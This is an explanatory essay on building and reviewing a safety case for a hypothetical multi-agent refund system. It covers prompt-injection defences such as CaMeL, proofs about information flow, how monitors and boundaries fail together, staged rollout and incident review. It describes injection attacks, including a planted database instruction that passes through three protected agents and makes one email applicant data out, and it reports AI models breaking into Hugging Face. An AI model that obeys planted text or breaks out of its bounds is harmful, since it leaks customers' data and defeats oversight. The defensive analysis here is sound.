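Strict enforcement can make agents much less useful. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as without the checks. Their own agent completed about twice as many runs as CaMeL with checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This was partly because its plans can mark chosen pieces of untrusted data as trusted.

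In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Refund requests are similar because the company wants the customer's claim to influence the payment, but the claim may be a lie. Rules about where data came from can't be used to distinguish honest claims from lies, so information-flow control can do a lot to support Claim B but little to support Claim A (at most 1 wrongful refund in 1,000 requests).

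### Combining guarantees about the parts

Proving something about 50 agents at once is hard, so engineers usually prove something about each part and then combine the results. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part comes with a promise that holds as long as certain assumptions do. The refund company might prove the following:

- The intake service attaches the right customer number to each request.
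- If the number is right, the record service gives the helper only that customer's record.
- If the helper has only that record, its reply contains no other customer's data.

Each promise supplies the assumption for the next, so together they show that no reply contains another customer's data. If the company changes the record service, it has to redo only one of the three proofs.

The argument can fail if it is circular. Suppose the helper's summaries are accurate as long as the checker corrects them properly, and the checker corrects them properly as long as the summaries are accurate. Both statements are true even if every summary and every correction is wrong, because the condition in each statement is then false. For many properties, engineers can fix this by proving that neither part can be the first to fail.

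The standard rule for combining proofs works for a property that can be checked by watching a single run, such as a total staying below $500. Noninterference can't be checked this way because it also depends on what would have happened if the secret had been different. McLean (1996) explains in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* that the rule doesn't cover information-flow properties of this kind.

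Daryl McCullough studied the problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). In a small example of what can go wrong, two services handle confidential messages, and each publishes only whether the number it has handled is odd or even. Each also sends out a random number of dummy messages and includes them in its count, so an outsider learns nothing from its published answer.

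If the services are connected so that each one's dummy messages go to the other, both count all the dummies, but only the first also counts real messages from customers. If the first has handled 8 messages and the second 7, an outsider sees "even" and "odd" and learns that at least one real message has arrived, although neither service leaks anything on its own.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that a system built from parts with noninterference also has it if the parts don't send information back to each other, and gave a method for connecting parts that do. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough proposed a different property, restrictiveness, which a system has whenever all its connected parts have it. The refund team's lead and helpers send messages in both directions, so the company can't assume that the team has noninterference just because each agent does.

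### An attack that passes through three protected agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in modern agents. They built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

The lead and the database agent both followed their plans. But the lead pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. Because the untrusted text now came from the lead, that agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data out.

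Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any team with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change what the team does, even if each agent is protected. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as looking something up and passing on the result.

The proposed solution is to give each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions. The user's request and other trusted information then determine every step the group of agents could take.

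In tests with 949 attack cases for each of five models, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with the two inputs. If the refund team faced 100 attacks a day, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about 73 successful attacks a year. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because 949 runs without a successful attack show only that a model's rate is below about 0.3%. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the proof.

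The protection made the agents less useful, mainly because an agent that plans everything in advance can't add a step it later needs. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the inputs lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point, so the losses may keep shrinking as models improve.

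The proof covers teams shaped like a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from only one other. A lead agent with 49 helpers qualifies, but not if the helpers also read one another's case notes. The researchers' software also inherits CaMeL's gap in tracking unchanged variables, so it may not fully enforce the rule they proved. Untrusted data can still determine which planned steps the agents take. If the plan is to pay whenever a customer reports a lost parcel, a false report triggers a payment without breaking any rule.

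### Attaching probabilities to each layer

Some guarantees about agents can only be probabilistic. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a safe agent needs three separate checks because the information for each becomes available at a different time. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The last column gives the equivalent for the refund team.

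| Layer | Robot | Refund team |
|---|---|---|
| User (before looking at the world) | Does the plan visit only permitted rooms? | Does the refund policy allow this plan? |
| Operational (before acting) | Is the room open to the robot right now? | Is the share of fraudulent requests within the limit the case assumes? |
| Functional (while acting) | Is the arm gentle enough as it hands over the water? | Does each payment stay within its limits? |

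If p_U is the probability that the user layer works, p_O|U that the operational layer works given that the user layer did, and p_F|OU that the functional layer works given that both others did, then

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

With the illustrative values that Bensalem and colleagues use, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86, so roughly one run in seven would be unsafe. To meet Claim A regardless of how the failures are related, the three layers' failure rates would have to total no more than 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 3,000 each.

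The formula is true of any three events, so its value as evidence depends on where the probabilities come from. Bensalem and colleagues base theirs loosely on published tests of other systems, such as a tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules. They say that nobody can yet estimate these figures properly for a real agent. Each step depends on earlier ones, so the usual statistical methods don't work, and a new base model means measuring everything again. They call their bounds a target for certification, not a certificate that anyone could use today.

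They also cover only single agents, and consider extending the work to groups their most important unfinished task. That extension would need a further check to trace each message back to a person authorized to send it.

For Claim A, the refund company would do better to measure the whole team's error rate directly. Dividing it into layers would mainly help staff find out which check failed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

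*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious programme, which aims to prove that an AI system will behave safely in the world. The programme needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect everything around it; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the refund team, the world model would have to describe customers, couriers, banks and fraudsters.

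*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists three lines of work in this area: building large systems out of small verified parts, turning some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, and building world models with formal guarantees. The report says such world models are still hard to build. The refund company could use the second approach for routine cases. If the rule is to pay when an unopened item arrives within 30 days, a short program can apply it, and the agents can handle the other cases.

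Most of the concrete progress described here has been in software, where the "world" is a list of permitted actions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models suitable for proofs, and points to early work on measuring how much a simplified model differs from the original. The paper proposes a research programme and does not present a working system.

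Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the best-known case against the programme. A proof is about symbols, so it can only cover a model of the physical world. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve things too complex to model well, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to rely on. A model could predict 99.9% of refund requests correctly and get the fraudulent ones wrong.

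The objection about scale is weaker than it seems, because a proof doesn't have to check every state individually. If each of 50 agents could be in just ten states, the team could be in 10⁵⁰, far too many to check one by one. The proof about the $500 limit still covers every possible sequence of payments in a few lines.

Supporters can also reply that a world model can allow for anything that might happen instead of predicting it, as Moon and Varshney do with the language model. This works well for limits, but not for Claim A. If customers might do anything, they might all lie convincingly, and then no proof can show that wrongful refunds stay below 1 in 1,000. The company would have to assume something about how many customers lie and how often the agents notice. It can learn both only by measuring, so the proof would add little to the measurements.

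### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, companies could reasonably ignore most of this because proofs took so much work. Few would spend 20 person-years verifying a refund system. But the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in little more than a day, is strong evidence that AI has greatly reduced the work long proofs require.

The same is starting to happen with software. In Moon and Varshney's work, AI models wrote the specification, the model of the system and the proof. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and the computer checked each part of the proof in under three seconds. PocketFlow is tiny, so this doesn't show that a full payment system would be as easy to verify.

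However, mathematicians had agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem states long before the agents started. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what a refund team should do. If a written policy allows refunds for items that arrive "damaged", two experienced employees might disagree about whether a scratched box counts. Even a perfect proof based on the wrong definition would be little evidence that the team handles refunds correctly.

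Moon and Varshney ran into a version of this problem. Their system started from a template of safety rules, and one of the programs they verified did something the template had no field for. In one setup, the AI left the nearest field empty. The rule about that field was true because the field contained nothing that could break it, just as "every payment in the log is under $500" is true of an empty log. The specification passed the proof checker and all three extra tests meant to catch bad specifications.

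Proofs that are easy to produce can help with specifications too. Before relying on a rule, the company can ask an AI to look for ways the company could lose money without the rule being broken. For the $500 limit, a good search should find the customer with two case numbers. The company can also deliberately break the system to test whether the proof fails, and redo the proof after every update. These checks will reveal many bad specifications, but someone who understands refunds still has to decide which outcomes are wrong, and I expect that to remain the slow part.

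### What is worth proving

| Target | Worth proving now | What still needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the agents | The $500 limit, the list of permitted actions, and the rule about who may receive each reply | Whether the live system matches the model |
| The group | That no text from a customer or tool enters another agent's instructions, and that the listed permissions can't combine into a leak | Channels missing from the list, such as shared notes or timing |
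| The agents' behaviour | Routine decisions that the company has turned into ordinary code | Whether the agents judge the remaining refunds correctly |

The company should start with proofs about the software, since they are the cheapest and support Claim B the most. They would also justify some of the initial confidence that the company's statistical calculation needs, which would shorten the leak-free period required to support the claim. How much the proofs can raise that confidence depends on how well the company has checked that the live system matches the one in the proofs, so it should keep running its boundary tests every day.

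## Putting the case together, reviewing it and keeping it valid

The refund company now has test results, proofs and drill times, and it has to combine them into one argument that a reviewer can challenge. The table summarizes the case, using invented results in which the tests went well.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: at most 1 wrongful refund in 1,000 requests | The error rate on past requests carries over to new ones | 8 wrongful refunds in 17,000 random requests | Fraudsters find a trick that works on every helper | Release while fraudulent requests stay below 1% |
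| B: at most one leak of customer data a year on average | A monitor blocks most attempts to disclose data, and the boundary around the agents blocks nearly all the rest | Planted cases, daily boundary tests and a proof of the reply rule | One fault defeats both safeguards | Release once the two run separately |
| The team refuses at most 1 valid request in 100 | Staff recheck a random sample of refusals | 3 wrong refusals in 1,000 valid requests | Customers lie less in the sample than in disputes | Release, with appeals to a person |
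| A fault costs at most $77,000 before staff stop the team | The payment service enforces an hourly cap and a one-hour delay | Timed drills, each detected within three hours | A slow fraud never sets off an alarm | Release, with a daily audit |
| Staff can find out what the team did | The agents can't change the main record | Staff reconstructed 50 completed cases | Agents talk through a channel nobody listed | Release with fixed-field case notes |

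A reviewer should probably start with the defeaters. If they all look easy to rebut, the authors have probably left out the hard ones.

### Combining the safeguards behind Claim B

Suppose the system handles 10,000 requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 leads a helper to try to send data to the wrong person. That makes one attempt a day, or 365 a year. If the monitor blocks 79% of them before any data leaves, about 77 a year reach the boundary. To keep failures to one a year, the boundary may fail at most once in 77 attempts.

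The company can test for a failure rate that low, because about 230 staged attempts without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence. Testing Claim B directly would take 11 million leak-free requests. The 230 have to be attempts that the monitor missed, because those are the ones the boundary has to stop. At a 21% miss rate, testers would need to stage about 1,100 attempts to get 230 misses.

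The multiplication goes wrong if the company tests each safeguard separately and they share a weakness. Suppose the boundary failed 1 time in 100 in its own tests, which suggests 0.77 leaks a year. However, both safeguards rely on the customer number that the intake service attaches to each request. If that number is wrong, the monitor sees a reply that matches its recipient, and the gateway sends it. If this happens in 5% of the attempts that the monitor misses, the expected number of leaks is

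77 × 0.05 + 77 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 4.6 a year

To meet Claim B, the company would have to reduce that 5% to below about 0.3%. Staged attempts will reveal the problem only if some of them include a wrong customer number.

An outage can have the same effect. If one faulty update switches off both safeguards, the company should expect about one leak a day until they are back on. Anthropic's weapons filters failed to cover some chats for eleven months, and an outage that long would mean about 335 leaks. The monitor and the gateway should therefore run on separate machines, and no single update should be able to change both.

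Attackers could also make more attempts. If they made ten times as many, the boundary would have to fail no more than once in 770 attempts. The company's main argument for Claim B should therefore be that a helper in a clean sandbox has no other customer's data to send. The multiplication is a useful check on that argument and gives the company a number to watch after launch.

### Which gaps forbid release

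The company should not release the system if a missing item means that the possible loss has no limit or that nobody would notice a loss. If other items are missing, the company can narrow the agents' permissions until it could tolerate the worst result.

| Missing item | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Boundary test on the live settings | No access to customer data |
| Spending limit enforced by the payment service | No payments |
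| Stop command that works without the agents' cooperation | No release |
| Record that the agents can't change | No release |
| Named person who accepts the remaining risk | No release |
| Error rate for one type of request, such as gifts | Staff handle that type |
| Red-team test of the whole group | Low payment limit and no shared notes |
| Measured monitoring coverage | Assume the monitor catches nothing, and lower the cap |
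| Formal proof of a limit | Test the limit more heavily |

Most of the items required for release are ordinary software that a competent team could build and test in weeks. Items that take longer, such as measuring error rates for rare requests, are mostly required only for broader permissions. A company can therefore be strict about the first group without delaying the launch much.

The amount of evidence should grow with the blast radius, the most damage the system could do with the access it has. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) similarly advises that a single agent for one team in one region can start with the basics, and that the company can add practices as it adds agents, users, sensitive data and regions. But the number of agents alone is a poor measure of blast radius, because one agent that can delete the customer database is more dangerous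 than 50 that can only track parcels.

| What the refund team can do | Worst result | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers where their refund is | Wrong answers, or one customer's details sent to an intruder | Settings check, boundary test and a few hundred test requests |
| Pay up to $50, with a cap of $1,000 an hour | A few thousand dollars before staff notice | The above, plus an error-rate test and stopping drills |
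| Pay up to $500, with the current customer's record | $77,000 and some customers' data | The full case, with outside review |
| Search the whole database | 2 million records | Probably none would be enough, so remove the permission |

### What waiting costs

Delaying deployment can also do harm. If staff wrongly pay 1 request in 500 and the agents would wrongly pay 1 in 2,000, each day of delay means 15 more wrongful refunds. At $500 each, that costs $7,500 a day, or $225,000 a month. Honest customers also wait longer for their money.

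Suppose a reviewer wants another month of testing to look for a flaw that is 5% likely to exist and would cost at most $77,000. The expected loss is at most $3,850, about what half a day's delay would cost, so the company should launch and keep looking. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that would expose 2 million records, at a cost of $50 each. The expected loss is $1 million. If a month of testing had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, it would save $500,000 on average, which is more than the delay would cost. The case for waiting is stronger because customers would bear much of the loss.

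These probabilities are guesses, and a team that wants to launch will tend to guess low. But the comparison at least stops a reviewer from demanding months of work on a small, reversible risk. A narrower release is often better than a full launch or a delay. The company could launch with low payment limits while it tests the record service for another month.

### What access a reviewer needs

The people who built the refund team want to launch it, so someone else should check their case. Recent arguments about reviewing AI developers are a useful guide to the terms of that check.

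After the Hugging Face break-in, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators would try to find out what caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address it. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

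METR had much less access when it investigated the break-in itself. It could not run the model behind about 95% of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated that model. In a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), METR also lists OpenAI's own investigation process among the subjects out of scope.

The refund company can offer most of this access easily. A reviewer should be able to:

- run the full copy of the team and plant faults in it
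- read the live settings, not just the approved ones
- choose which past cases to examine
- see failed tests and abandoned versions
- talk to refund staff and the people on night duty without a manager present

The company can't offer the base model's training data, because the vendor controls it. The company's contract should at least require the vendor to give notice of updates and to help after an incident.

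The timing of a review also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, a reviewer who arrives a week before launch can do little about badly designed permissions. There is also some evidence that time inside a company helps evaluators find problems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

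Anthropic has since gone further by giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, responded that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The refund company should therefore keep its test scripts in a form that a second reviewer could run.

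### Who pays, and what the company may redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, some with strong social ties to AI companies' staff. Anthropic gives METR free access that is worth a lot of money, and can withdraw it. Gyges contrasts this with bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom a bank can't dismiss.

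METR concedes part of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which says that its need for good relationships with companies affected some judgment calls, including which redactions it contested. But METR does publish disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic, but the reviews still have value because outsiders learn things from them that they would not otherwise know.

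The refund company will probably have to pay its reviewer. It should pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict, and have the reviewer report to the board instead of the launch team. The board should also agree beforehand that if the reviewer objects, the launch can go ahead only if a named director overrules the objection in writing. It might be better for an insurer that covers data leaks to hire the reviewer, since the insurer loses money if the reviewer misses something.

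Redaction can make a review much less useful to outsiders. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and state whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's reading of it.

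Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that if reviewers publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a good investigation from a friendly one. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wants reviewers to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own view.

The refund company has fewer secrets to protect than Anthropic. It can reasonably redact customers' details, passwords and the exact signals it uses to detect fraud, but it should still disclose the number of tests and failures, the thresholds, the reviewer's conclusion and the fact that it made redactions.

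None of this justifies withholding information from the reviewer, who can see confidential material without ever publishing it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), for example, describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for the most sensitive projects.

### Releasing the version that was tested

A company can test one version of its agents and accidentally release another. The second part of Microsoft's guide, *Release and operations*, is about preventing this on Foundry, its service for running agents. By default, Foundry sends users to the newest version of an agent, so a developer who creates a new version to test it has already released it, as Microsoft's setup instructions confirm.

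The guide's solution is to do things in a particular order:

1. Pin the live service to the current version.
2. Create the new version and write down its exact identifier.
3. Test that version before any user can reach it.
4. Have a person approve it, and promote the same identifier. Looking up "latest" again after the test could select a different version.

With a group of agents, the company has to do this for the whole combination. If the lead, the helpers and the checker each have an old and a new version in service, customers could encounter eight combinations, and the company may have tested only one. The refund company should keep a single list of every version, instruction, tool and setting, and release or roll back everything on it together.

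Settings also need an owner because, according to the guide, people using the web portal, automated pipelines and security software can all change them. Under the guide, each region is also a separate release, and a backup region counts only after the company has practised switching to it.

Pinning a version doesn't guarantee that the controls around it are ready. In October 2026, Microsoft listed Foundry's network egress controls as a preview feature. Microsoft provides no service guarantee for preview features and does not recommend them for production. A company that relied on these controls for Claim B would need a second barrier.

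Reversing a release is easier than making one. In the process Microsoft describes, a new version moves through development, test and production, with a check at each stage. A team reverses the release by pointing the service back at the previous version.

### Expanding in stages

Even the right version should not get all the traffic at once. The company can begin with shadow running, in which the agents receive copies of real requests and decide what they would do, while staff make the actual decisions. The payment service and the gateway discard the agents' commands.

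| Stage | Requests a day | Limit per request | Most it could pay in a day | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 10,000 copies | None paid | $0 | At most 10 wrongful decisions in 17,000 |
| Small share | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | Two weeks without a double payment, and a successful live stop |
| Larger share | 500 | $200 | $100,000 | At most 10 wrongful refunds in 17,000, which takes 34 days |
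| Half | 5,000 | $500 | $2.5 million | Two weeks without a suspension |
| Full service | 10,000 | $500 | $5 million | Renewal of the case |

The daily maximums leave out the hourly cap, which would reduce the last two considerably.

Shadow running is safe and gives plenty of data, but the agents can't ask customers questions, and fraudsters can't adapt to decisions they never see. The small share tests both interactions, but it is a poor test of teamwork because 100 requests spread over a day would rarely keep two helpers busy at once. The company could hold the requests and release them in one batch, which would keep the whole team working at its normal rate for about 14 minutes.

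Leaks are too rare for any of these stages to provide much evidence about Claim B. For that claim, the company should expand only if attempted disclosures stay near one a day, the rate assumed in its case.

The schedule takes about three months, including a month to check the shadow decisions. If the vendor replaces the base model every three months, the company would have to repeat the schedule at about the time it reached full service.

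The company can shorten later rounds by running the old and new versions on the same requests. If they agree on 98% of 17,000 requests, staff need to check only the 340 disagreements. At five minutes each, that takes about 28 hours instead of 1,400. The new version's wrongful refunds can't exceed the old version's total plus the new version's wrongful refunds among the disagreements. The daily audit provides an estimate of the old version's total, so the company can skip most of the checking without assuming that the new version is as good.

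### Changes that void the case

The company should list in advance which changes void the case, and what it has to redo before the changed system can run.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Error rates, red-team results and monitoring coverage | Side-by-side run, attacks and planted cases |
| New tool or permission | Containment, maximum loss and proofs about permitted actions | Boundary test, list of functions and check for harmful combinations |
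| Reworded prompt or refund policy | Error rates and resistance to injections | Side-by-side run, and attacks on the changed part |
| More agents | Behaviour under load and time to stop | Full-load drill |
| New counterparty, such as customers' AI agents | Share of fraudulent requests and assumptions about attackers | Red-team test with the new kind of attacker |

The proof of the $500 limit would still hold if the model were replaced because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the agents. Doubling the team to 100 agents is riskier than it looks because it raises the number of pairs of agents from 1,225 to 4,950, and the payment service may not be able to handle twice as many commands.

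Redoing all this for every corrected typo would be excessive. The company could collect small prompt changes and test them together once a month, testing urgent fixes sooner.

### When to suspend the team

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, so the company also needs live indicators with fixed limits.

| Indicator | Suspend when | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Live settings | They differ from the approved list | Everything, automatically |
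| Payments missing from the agents' logs | Staff can't explain one within a day | Payments |
| Wrongful refunds in a weekly audit of 3,500 requests | There are nine or more | Payments |
| Attempted disclosures that reach the boundary | There are six or more in a week | Outgoing messages |
| Confirmed data leaks | There is one | Outgoing messages |
| Share of fraudulent requests | It exceeds 1% | Payments without staff approval |

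A team exactly at Claim A's limit would average 3.5 wrongful refunds in the weekly audit, and would reach nine by chance only about once in two years. If the true rate rose to five times the limit, the audit would almost certainly detect it within a week. At twice the limit, detection would take about four weeks on average. If checking each request takes five minutes, the audit would need about seven full-time people.

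Claim B is based on about 1.5 attempts a week reaching the boundary, so six in a week would happen by chance about once in five years. Seeing six would therefore warn the company before any data leaves, although it can't count attempts that neither safeguard notices. One confirmed leak doesn't disprove Claim B, but whatever caused it may still be happening.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The refund team would handle 70,000 requests in a week. The person on duty should therefore suspend the system before looking for an explanation.

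*If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model meant harm, and that closer study has mostly found benign reasons. The company needs to know the reason because a misread policy and a deliberate deception need different fixes, but it should not be the only judge of what happened. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that a developer reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but not certify its own account as final. For a serious leak, the outside reviewer should also approve the restart.

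The case should expire every three months even if nothing has changed, so that someone has to reread the argument. The company should withdraw the system altogether if it is suspended twice for the same reason, or if the vendor retires the old model before the new one has passed.

The company can suspend the team of agents only if someone else can handle the refunds. At five minutes each, 10,000 requests a day would take about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. If the company has dismissed its refund staff, whoever is on duty will be reluctant to suspend the agents, because customers would go unpaid. The company should keep enough trained people for urgent cases, use ordinary software for routine ones, and tell customers in advance that some refunds may take a few extra days.
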